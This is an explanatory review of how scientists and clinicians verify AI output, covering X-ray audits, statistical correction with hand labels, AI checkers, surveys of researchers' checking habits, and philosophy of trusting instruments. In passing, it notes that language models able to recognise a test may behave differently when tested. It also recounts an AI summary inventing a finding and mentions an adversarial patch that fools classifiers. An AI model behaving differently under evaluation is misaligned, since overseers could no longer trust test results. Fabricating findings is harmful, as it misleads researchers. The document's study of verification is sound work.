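Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose an independent check on an AI tool that would report normal chest X-rays by itself and leave the others to radiologists. UK rules do not yet allow this use. Developers can set such a tool to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but in published studies, tools set this way cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Once radiologists stop reading the cleared X-rays, the hospital can no longer find errors by comparing their reports with the tool's. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the cleared X-rays.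 They doubt that complaints and incident reports would be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

Suppose the tool has cleared 10,000 X-rays. Radiologists reread 500 chosen at random and find five with an abnormality that the tool missed. The estimated error rate is 1%, or about 100 of the 10,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 30 to 230 patients. The hospital can decide whether that rate is acceptable, but it does not know who most of the patients with missed abnormalities are.

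An estimate based on rereading a sample of X-rays is sound only if the sample is random, so software should pick the X-rays rather than staff, who might choose interesting ones. A hospital may deliberately reread a larger share of X-rays from high-risk patients if it records each X-ray's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

The audit will also miss errors that the radiologists share with the tool. If the tool misses mainly faint nodules, and radiologists also overlook half of them, the audit will find only about half of the tool's errors. A later CT scan is a more independent check, though few patients will have one. Radiologists may also look less carefully at an X-ray if they know that the tool called it normal. The hospital can avoid this by mixing the audited X-rays into the radiologists' ordinary work. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists some normal X-rays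 anyway, because people who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

### Prediction-powered inference

Scientists often use AI to label data because they want an overall figure, such as the share of papers that report a certain method. A small random sample with trustworthy labels can correct that figure as well as show how wrong it was. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general way to do this in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023). For a share or an average, the formula is:

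estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *f*(*xⱼ*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the AI's label for an item, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and *y* is the label a person gives it. The first term is the average AI label over a large set of *N* items. The second is the average difference between human and AI labels in a random sample of *n*.

Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 items and finds 12% positive. People label another 400 by hand and find that the model made 16 false positives and 4 false negatives. The average difference between the human and model labels is (4 − 16)/400 = −3%, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

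Both terms contribute uncertainty. The variance of the AI's labels is 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 0.106. The differences are −1 for a false positive, +1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 20/400 − 0.03² ≈ 0.049. The 95% margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.106/10,000 + 0.049/400), or about 2.3 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 12% | 0.6 points |
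| 400 hand labels alone | 9% | 2.8 points |
| Both combined | 9% | 2.3 points |

The AI labels alone give the smallest margin of error but the least accurate estimate, because a larger sample does not remove the model's bias. Combining them with the 400 hand labels is a modest improvement on using the hand labels alone. It gives a margin of 2.3 points, which would take about 610 hand labels without the AI.

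The gain is larger when the model is more accurate. With 40 errors among the 400 items and the same average difference, the margin would be more than 3 points, and the scientist would do better to ignore the AI labels.

Any errors in the hand labels carry over into the correction. If the labellers see the AI's answers first and, out of automation bias, accept half of its errors, they will record eight false positives and two false negatives, and the corrected estimate will be 10.5% instead of 9%. The 400 items must also come from the same population as the 10,000, and a correction for the whole population may be wrong for a subgroup. The method cannot identify which of the other labels are wrong, so it is better suited to surveys than to diagnosis.

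### AI models as checkers

A second AI model costs much less than an expert and can check every output instead of a sample. But it may share the first model's errors, because language models learn from much of the same text. Two copies of one model differ only by chance.

Suppose all copies of a model share blind spots that cover 3.2% of errors, and each copy independently misses 7% of the rest. One copy then misses about 10% of all errors, and two copies both miss about 3.7%, as in the earlier example. But a hundred copies would still all miss 3.2%. Using models from different companies helps to the extent that their blind spots differ.

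A large translation project suggests that AI checks can miss errors in AI work. In 2026, Rammal and colleagues used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean, and other AI systems did most of the checking for meaning. Eigner and colleagues, citing Bastounis's paper, report that many of the resulting statements were wrong. Ding and colleagues give an older example from the chemistry system ChemCrow, whose developers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Of nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that fed their results back into further research without human help, only one had outside validation within that loop, and it predates language-model agents.

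AI checking can still help when a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs in ordinary language with another that looks for flaws and sends flawed proofs back for revision. In February 2026 it solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a challenge set by mathematicians, the best result of any entrant. The score does not show how much the checker contributed.

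Judgements of quality are much harder to check, since nobody has an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, which ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and the model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

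Discussion makes two people's opinions less independent, so Baig and colleagues did not count agreement between researchers who had talked to each other. Instead, they compared each preference with scores from the other pair of researchers who had read the proposal, and estimated that an experienced researcher would get 77% of the test right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%. A model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60% on a test of this length, and the other models all scored in that range.

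Some of the failures were unrelated to research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

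The researchers tested five models at several levels of effort, and only Fable 5 improved consistently, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that scored near chance, although a version of it solved nine open mathematics problems in Khaitan's study. Skill at problems with provable answers does not seem to carry over to this kind of judgement.

The human figure also needs care because it applies to pairs that the researchers selected for clear preferences. Before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *TASTE*, objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this objection, since researchers had only six minutes per proposal before the discussions (90 minutes for 15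 proposals). The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded, which could only be found out by doing it.

### Rules for admitting a checking tool

If AI produces results faster than people can read them, other AI agents will probably do much of the checking by running specialised software. Eigner and colleagues propose a framework for this in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. It distinguishes the claim in a paper from the artefact that a tool actually checks, such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script. The tool can show that the artefact is right, but someone has to compare the artefact with the claim. A tool must meet five criteria before its results count:

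- *Documented meaning.* The documentation makes clear what a result such as "true" or "converged" says about the artefact.
- *A validation record.* There is evidence that the tool works, of a kind that suits it, such as a small trusted kernel or a tested library.
- *Versioning.* Someone else can repeat the run with the same version.
- *Complete output.* The agent can see everything the tool returns, including warnings and failures.
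- *A known ground of trust.* The result rests on a stated basis, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or numerical calculation within a stated tolerance.

Clinical laboratory staff would recognize the criteria for validation and versions. The ground of trust is included to make the checks more independent, because a group should combine tools with at least two different grounds. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume tools with different grounds fail in different cases, and they cite Knight and Leveson's experiment as a reason to doubt this.

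Other rules deal with mistranslation. The agent fixes the list of claims before running any tool, so that it cannot swap a hard claim for an easier one. It writes the code for each tool from the original claim, because translating one tool's code for another would copy any misreading. It then restates each piece of code in plain words for comparison with the claim. An auditor also changes details in a check to see whether the result changes. For example, a check that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every whole number *n* should fail if the auditor changes the 6 to a 7.

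People make the decisions that the software cannot. They state the claims, review how the agent interpreted them, decide what to do about each mismatch and accept or reject the final verdicts. In a small demonstration, the agent checked the claim that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ for non-negative *x* is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is a rounded figure and false if it is exact. The agent tested both readings and left the researcher to choose between them. Of the three tools it used, Lean and the Wolfram Language determined whether each reading was true, while MATLAB found the right value but could not prove that it was the maximum.

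The demonstration covered two claims and did not include the audit. One AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code for all three tools, so the same misreading could have appeared in all three and made them agree perfectly. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer. They have not measured how many mismatches the framework catches or how much work it takes, and propose to measure both using claims whose correct verdicts they already know.

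## How scientists check AI output in practice

Scientists mostly check AI output quickly and informally, judging by a survey of researchers who write code. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked researchers to describe one recent programming task for which they had used an AI tool, and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. They collected 527 accounts in July and August 2025 and could classify 506. The most common tasks were preparing data, drawing graphs and fixing errors in code.

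| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph | 16.2% |
| Relied on own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
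| Did the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI tool | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts mention only one check. Running a program shows that the computer can carry out the instructions, but not that they are the right ones.

O'Brien and colleagues think a check's formality matters less than whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the researcher and the AI. Documentation, known results, colleagues, hand calculations and, to some extent, a second AI tool can provide such evidence. At most 101 of the 506 accounts (20%) mention any of these checks, assuming no account mentions more than one.

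The real shares are probably higher, because people don't write down everything they do. The researchers also counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly referred to a set of automated tests. Still, 29% of respondents said they use unit tests at least about half the time when programming, but only 3% mentioned automated tests when describing what they had done with AI-generated code. Unit tests check small pieces of a program automatically, and many of the tasks may have been too small to need automated tests.

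### Matching the check to the task

Researchers adjusted their checking to the task to some extent. Of the accounts of asking for help with an error, 35% mention running the code as the only check. Of the accounts involving mathematical and scientific computing, 12% do, and more than half describe several checks.

Researchers can check some output at a glance, such as whether the AI made the lines on a graph thicker. But a graph of wrongly filtered data can look normal, and several respondents treated any graph as proof of its own correctness. Error fixes are harder to judge. If the error message goes away, the AI may have added a missing bracket or removed a line the program needed. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell from respondents' accounts which had happened, and they do not say that researchers check too little.

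A few respondents tested AI-generated code much as a technologist tests a scanner. One ran the code on two small data files they had made, for which the right answer was easy to work out. Another used a small dataset with a known regression result. A third did not fully understand the mathematics of a function they needed, so they built a set of test inputs and confirmed that the function returned what they expected.

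Checking can also become less thorough as a project goes on. One respondent admitted to reading the code less as it became longer and more complicated, and just running it to see what happened. Errors are usually hardest to notice at that stage, because more of the program depends on code that nobody has read.

### Experience and confidence

The survey found almost no sign that experienced programmers check differently from beginners. Years of programming experience were unrelated to the number of checks people reported, and people who mentioned any of the five most common checks had about as much experience as those who did not.

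Experience did affect confidence. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do the task alone, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. Programmers with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. One explanation is that beginners use AI for work they could not otherwise do, while experienced programmers use it to save time.

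If so, the same check is less useful when a beginner does it. Someone who has fitted a hundred regression models may notice that a coefficient is ten times too large, while someone fitting their first has little to compare it with. The experiments on training are consistent with this, since warnings seemed to help mainly when people could recognise the right answer.

The survey's most worrying result is that people's confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported, or to how many (a correlation of 0.05). That confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30).

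Laboratory staff are confident in a result because the control was within its limits. If researchers are instead confident in their checking because they already trust the tool, those who trust it too much will also feel that they have checked enough. The correlation between confidence in the AI and confidence in evaluation does not prove that this happens. One accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other (0.33²), and written accounts are a crude record of what people did. Some respondents may also have had good reason to trust both the tool and their own judgement.

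The sample also has limits. Almost all the respondents were in the United States, 40% were student research assistants, and people who answer a survey about programming are probably more interested in it than most. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62%. Few used agents, which can now write a program, run it, fix its errors and write tests for it. A researcher who uses an agent may have much more code to check, and may mostly be judging whether the agent's tests are good.

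### Checking claims about the literature

A researcher can run a program, but a summary of the literature has no equivalent. The usual check is to open the papers.

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, explore the literature for 60 to 90 minutes while thinking aloud. The participants used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, Elicit, which summarises papers with language models, and a language model of their choice. Watching people work avoids the memory errors of surveys, but people who know they are being watched may check more carefully than usual.

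The most common complaint was that the tools sounded sure of everything. Gautam, in UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* (2026), recalls that the more confident a tool sounded, the more suspicious the researchers became. This suspicion can reduce over-reliance, but it does not help a reader tell right claims from wrong ones if the tool uses the same tone for both.

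Many of the participants checked who had written a recommended paper, and accepted the suggestion only if they knew and respected the author. This takes seconds and draws on their knowledge of the field, but it tests the paper rather than the AI's summary, which can be wrong even when the author is excellent. It also favours established names and fails in unfamiliar fields, where researchers need the most help. The participants did take the stakes into account. They used AI freely to brainstorm and draw up reading lists, but read the most important papers themselves.

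*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who study how well results in animals predict results in people. They had come across invented publications, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries in AI output. Several checked the output against the original papers or another tool, and one stopped using AI to find literature after finding too many sources that did not exist. Another said that AI made it much faster to write a search query, but that most of the time still went on reading the results.

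That researcher's experience shows why a faster tool may save less time than it seems to. Suppose a literature review takes two hours of searching and eighteen of reading. If AI cuts the searching to 12 minutes, the review takes 18.2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 9%. To save more, the researcher would also have to read less, and so rely more on the accuracy of the summaries.

An invented finding can be almost impossible to detect from the summary alone. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) asked Claude to summarise a paper Illingworth had written about workshops in which community groups wrote poems about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper had not examined memory, and that figure appeared nowhere in it.

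Illingworth noticed only because the paper was familiar, which suggests a simple test. Before relying on a tool to summarise other people's papers, a scientist can ask it to summarise several they know well, such as their own. These may be easier or harder to summarise than the papers the scientist needs to read, so a good result is encouraging but does not guarantee that the tool's other summaries will be accurate.

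Missing papers are harder to detect than invented ones. A reader can look up every reference in an AI summary without learning that the tool left out studies that disagree with the summary. Ai2, a non-profit that develops AI models, interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Some feared that a tool might retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. For a similar reason, one interviewee, a drug-development researcher, never relied on a single AI tool. A second tool helps if it searches a different database, but less if both tools rank papers by citation count.

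The scientists in Ai2's interviews also wanted to know about more than whether an agent's answer was right, such as whether it had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened. An agent that reads confidential data about study participants has done something wrong even if its analysis is correct. Checking the result will not reveal this, so the scientist needs a record of the agent's actions.

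Ai2 proposes to test for these concerns, for example by measuring whether a literature-review agent overlooks contradictory evidence. It has not yet done so. The interviews identify problems worth testing for, but they cannot establish how common those problems are because they covered 17 people from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys.

### How much time checking takes

Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech have tried to estimate how much effort checking takes. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

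In Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Codreanu says that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. If the seven hours do not already allow for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has a net gain of five and a quarter hours.

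These figures show how long scientists spend checking, but not whether they spend enough time on it. Forty-two minutes could be ample for someone who uses AI to polish English but far too little for someone who uses it to analyse a clinical trial. A scientist who trusts a tool too much will also report spending little time on checking and saving a lot of time overall.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a survey of scientists in the US and the UK, drawn from online panels. Hall points out that frequent users of AI may therefore be overrepresented. About 47% of respondents said they used AI intensively, and only 7% said they used it rarely or never.

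Many of the scientists were also falling behind on checking by experiment, which is slower. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI cannot easily clear this backlog. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built AI-run virtual laboratories, told Hall that robots can do only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

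A backlog of untested ideas makes it harder for scientists to learn how far to trust the tool. Suppose a model suggests 40 hypotheses and a group has time to test only the four that look best. If two are right, the group knows that its own selection did well, but it knows very little about the other 36. If it starts to assume that half of the untested ideas are right, it is applying the success rate of the four most promising ideas to the ones it passed over.

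A Japanese series for biologists, *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the way biologists live?"), argues that the difficulty of checking AI output influences what scientists use AI for. A scientist can judge a correction to their English by reading it, but needs an experiment to test a prediction about cells. The series cites a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers, in which about 44% said they used AI every time or almost every time they gathered information, and about 45% said the same of editing papers. The figure for peer review, which calls for more judgement, was 23.5%.

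The pattern fits the argument, but many journals restrict the use of AI in peer review, and language models became good at editing before they became good at most other tasks. Both facts would produce the same ranking even if scientists never considered how to check the output.

### What a follow-up message shows

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report, but companies that run AI models can study what people type. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages.

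The researchers measured how closely scientists supervised the AI by counting how often a request led to a follow-up message asking for clarification, checking or revision. On average, about a third of requests did. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary of the study by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

The one-third follow-up rate does not measure how often scientists check what ChatGPT gives them. A request to make a paragraph shorter counts as a follow-up but checks nothing. This may explain the high rate for writing, since authors often ask for several versions of a sentence with no error in it. The rate also leaves out checks made outside the conversation, such as running the code, opening the cited paper or asking a colleague.

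These two errors have opposite effects on the count, and either could be large. Suppose a scientist makes 100 requests and follows up on 34. If half of the follow-ups only ask for different wording, the conversations contain 17 checks. If the scientist also tests 40 of the remaining outputs on a computer or in a library, the true number of checks is 57.

Even when a scientist means a follow-up message as a check, it may be a weak one, because asking ChatGPT whether its answer is right adds no outside evidence. Reading the original source once would usually be a better check than sending several such messages.

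Comparisons within the data are more informative than the overall rate. For the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more scientific expertise. They may have been checking more carefully where mistakes were more likely or more serious, as calibrated trust would require. But the model may also have done worse on those requests, so scientists had to ask again to get anything useful.

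To protect privacy, the researchers had software sort the messages into categories and did not read them. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, Xu Yue (2026) mentions the objection that nobody could therefore confirm the categories by hand. If the software often mistook a new question for a follow-up, the rate would be too high. OpenAI also surveyed participants about the programme, and the most commonly named difficulty, cited by 45%, was the time needed to check and correct output.

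### Perceived and measured benefits

In the same study, 251 participants estimated how long their work would take without AI. Their answers imply that AI let them work about 1.9 times as fast at the same quality. They put the speedup at 2.8 times for research software and 1.35 times for administration, the lowest of eight activities.

Estimates like these can be badly wrong. In a trial METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

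In OpenAI's survey, METR's developers would have reported working 1.25 times as fast with AI (100/80), but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast (100/119). They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If scientists overestimated theirs by the same factor, the overall gain would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.3. The gain for software would fall to 1.9, and AI would slow down administration slightly.

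We have no particular reason to expect the same factor for scientists. METR's developers used early-2025 tools on code they knew so well that no model could match their expertise. Scientists often ask for help with a programming library they have never used, and a model has more to offer them there. O'Brien and colleagues cite another controlled experiment in which developers finished a task substantially faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

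The measured result is also out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably now faster with AI. It could not reliably say by how much, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study. The first trial still shows that experts who did a job themselves could not tell afterwards whether a tool had sped them up or slowed them down. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville made the same criticism of the OpenAI survey, adding that AI enthusiasts are especially poor judges of their own productivity.

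The estimates of time saved hold only if the work is equally good, and a scientist who overlooks an error will think that it is. When Epoch AI's staff graded AI output closely, they found faults in finished-looking work that a hurried reader might have accepted. An accurate estimate would account for the hours that someone later spends finding and correcting such faults.

None of the surveys, interviews and usage studies described here measured how many AI errors scientists miss. Measuring this would require planting errors in AI output, as the trial with physicians in Pakistan did, and giving it to scientists working in their own field. Giving some of them the same material under a colleague's name would show whether they check AI output more or less strictly than a colleague's work.

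### Companies that study their own products

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, Shan works there, and Chatterji divides his time between OpenAI and Duke University. OpenAI published the study on November 16, 2026, the same day it announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would extend free access to as many as 200,000 researchers. The three leaders of the Google study all work at Google or Google DeepMind. Anthropic published *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with its own model, eleven days before OpenAI's study.

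Only these companies have the records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analyses or run their own. A company can also choose who takes part. OpenAI's participants had applied for free access to ChatGPT, and scientists who had tried AI and given up on it were unlikely to apply. The finding that 98% of those surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field is therefore not very informative.

The companies' interests make some results more doubtful than others. OpenAI has reason to publicise a near-doubling of speed, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how many users struggle with checking. Google likewise has no obvious reason to exaggerate the growing backlog, although a company developing automated laboratories or agents to test hypotheses might welcome that finding. Ai2 is a non-profit, but it builds open AI tools for scientists, and its interviews support the case for tools that users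 can inspect. O'Brien's study, which provides the most information about how researchers check, has a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a charity with no AI product to sell.

### Comparison with a clinical laboratory

The table compares a clinical laboratory's routine with what researchers who use AI typically describe.

| | Clinical laboratory | Researchers using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Trained staff, and an outside organiser who sends samples | The person who made the request |
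| When | Before the first patient, then in every run, with outside samples three times a year | After each output, if the person thinks it necessary |
| Against what | Control material and samples of known value | Mostly the person's expectations, sometimes a known result |
| What counts as a pass | Limits set in advance | A judgement made on seeing the output |
| After a failure | Staff stop reporting, find the cause and retest earlier samples | The person asks again, corrects the output or does the task another way |
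| Who keeps the record | The laboratory, for inspectors to read | Often nobody, apart from the history of the conversation |

A laboratory tests its analyser and then reports hundreds of results without checking each one by another method. The analyser does the same job all day, so good control results are strong evidence that the next potassium measurement will be accurate. Researchers who use AI rarely test the tool itself, but they do look at individual outputs. This makes some sense, because a researcher may ask a model for a graph in the morning and a derivation in the afternoon, and a good graph is little evidence that the derivation is correct.

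Checking only individual outputs loses information about the tool's error rate. A researcher who finds a wrong reference usually corrects it and moves on without recording the error. Colleagues who use the same model then have to discover the fault themselves. If an update makes the mistake twice as common, nobody will notice, because there is no earlier count to compare against.

The person who judges the output is usually the person who wanted it. A scientist may have hoped for months that an analysis would show an effect, whereas a laboratory technician has no stake in whether a patient's potassium is 4.0 or 4.4. The scientist may check a result less carefully if it fits that hope. The laboratory's limits protect against this because staff set them before they see the result. A researcher could do something similar by writing down what a correct output should look like before asking for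 it.

Institutions are poorly placed to organise better checks, because many of them do not supply the tools. In the survey of 10,480 researchers, 45% used their main AI tool free of charge, 41% paid for it themselves, and only 11% had an institution that paid. Unlike a hospital, which knows which analysers it owns, a university may have no list of the models used to produce its published results. Training is also limited. Aiken and colleagues (2026), writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

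The easiest part of the laboratory's routine to copy is its record-keeping. For each output they check, the members of a group can note the model's version, the kind of task, how they checked the output and whether they found an error. If they find errors in 10 of 200 summaries, they can estimate the error rate at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. As with the audit of chest X-rays, the estimate is sound only if they chose the summaries at random, and it leaves out any errors their checks missed.

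## Whether AI models can be trusted on the same grounds as instruments

When a potassium analyser passes its tests, a clinical laboratory relies on it for the next patient's sample. That step depends on three premises:

- *Stability.* The analyser is in the same condition as when it passed.
- *Resemblance.* The patient's blood is like the test samples in every way that affects the measurement.
- *Indifference.* The analyser does not behave differently when someone is testing it.

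The laboratory measures control material every day, so it has evidence that the analyser is stable. Chemists also know what can interfere with the measurement, such as burst red blood cells, which helps them judge whether test samples resemble patient samples in the ways that matter. Staff may take special care with proficiency samples, but nobody checks whether the analyser itself behaves differently during a test, because an analyser, like a thermometer, can't detect that it is being tested.

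Trusting an instrument because of its test results assumes that it has not changed since the tests, that the tests resemble actual use, and that it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. All three assumptions need more support when the tool is an AI model. Companies change language models without notice, although frequent testing can reveal the changes. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the tests resemble actual use, and in particular about whether people who cannot follow a model's workings can know where its test results apply. The possibility that a tool behaves differently when tested has become a practical concern only recently, with language models that can recognise a test.

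### Duede's argument

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models and asks what justifies that reliance. Duede rejects three familiar answers.

The first ground for trust is past accuracy. Deep learning's overall record is no help, because researchers rarely publish their failed models. A particular model's record is better evidence, but only about cases like those in the test. D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with equal scores can rely on different patterns. In many fields, extreme cases are also far more common than a normal distribution would suggest.

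A model can score perfectly on a random test set and still fail on unusual cases that the set missed. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual case, and each turns up once in 100,000 cases. Together they make up 1% of all cases. A random test set of 10,000 will include only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, so a perfect score is almost no evidence about the other 905. Someone who could read the model's rule might work out which of them it would get wrong. For example, a doctor who knew that a skin-cancer model had learned to recognise rulers would not use it in a clinic that has none.

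The second answer is that scientists can trust a model as they trust an instrument. Duede divides instruments into two groups. Some, such as Geiger counters, depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron in a gas, which sets off an avalanche of other electrons that the device detects. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on known principles. Scientists can defend the equations and the numerical methods even if they can't follow every step.

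According to Duede, a deep learning model fits neither group. It runs on a physical computer, but its answers depend on the function it has learned, which could in principle be computed by hand. The order in which it multiplies and adds numbers is known, but nobody knows which principles that arithmetic implements or under what conditions they hold.

The third answer is that scientists can trust a model as they trust an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it has a good reputation. This is reasonable only because someone can examine the proof. Duede argues that nobody can examine a deep learning model's reasons for its answers, even if it has them. A map of the pixels that influenced a diagnosis shows how the output would respond to small changes in the image. Scientists would have to guess the model's reasons from that evidence, which they don't have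 to do with a colleague.

Duede concludes that trust in these models needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the models themselves. The argument about past accuracy is still strong, except that a good random test does bound the average error rate, which is enough for a scientist who needs only an average. The argument about experts is weaker now, because Duede was writing about models that return a classification or a number. A language model can return a proof, which a mathematician can examine whether or not it reflects how the model found it.

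*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (*Synthese*, 2024) is more optimistic than Duede's earlier paper in the same journal. It adapts a defence of science which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Similarly, if an AI model predicts well, the best explanation may be that it accurately represents important aspects of the world. But a model can also predict well by recognising rulers, without representing those aspects. The argument is more convincing when a model succeeds on cases quite unlike its training data.

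### Telescopes and aspirin

Early telescopes suggest that trust does not require understanding. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes, and people were right to rely on them. People also used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Duede argues that this trust was justified because a physical process connected these tools to the world and, once careful tests had established their limits, people did not control the results.

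The physical process behind an instrument can't have been the whole justification for trusting it, though. Martin Horky, who tried Galileo's telescope in Bologna in 1610, complained that it worked wonders on the ground but deceived people about the sky. He doubted that its success with objects on the ground carried over to objects in the sky. Anyone could check a view of a distant tower by walking to it, but there was no similar check for Jupiter. Saying that light passes through glass in a regular way would not have answered Horky. Other astronomers' sightings of the same moons, some made with their own telescopes, were more persuasive.

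The same is true of drugs. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors had good reason to give it to adults with headaches before John Vane explained how it works in 1971. But in the early 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Aspirin works by a physical process, as Duede's account requires, but its long record in adults had not shown that it was safe for children with flu.

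Trust therefore does not require a known mechanism, and the existence of an unknown one is not enough to justify it. A simple physical process does, however, behave regularly between the tested points, so a balance that is accurate at 10 g and 100 g is unlikely to be badly wrong at 50 g. Neural networks can lack this regularity. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a small printed patch that a research team designed to confuse image classifiers. People see a round jumble of colours, but classifiers tend to report a toaster whatever else is in the picture with the patch.

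Duede is right that instruments and neural networks differ, but the difference looks like one of degree, in how far we can generalize from test results to untested cases. We can generalize far from tests of a thermometer, less far from tests of a drug, and perhaps less far still from tests of a neural network.

### Computational reliabilism

The main opposing view starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect another.

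Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps, as long as the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require scientists to have reasons to think that their methods for establishing reliability are themselves reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends, whereas for a laboratory balance it ends at the definition of the kilogram.

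They name four sources of evidence for reliability. The table applies them to AlphaFold and to a general language model.

| Source of evidence | AlphaFold | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (the program does what its design specifies) and validation (its results match the world) | Other groups have rewritten the program, and biologists compare its predictions with experiments | No specification covers every request, and validation covers only the tasks someone has tested |
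| Robustness (different models agree) | Separate programs can predict the same protein, but they learn from much the same structures | Models from different companies can answer the same question, but they learn from much the same text |
| History of successes and failures | Years of use of the same version | Short, because new versions replace old ones |
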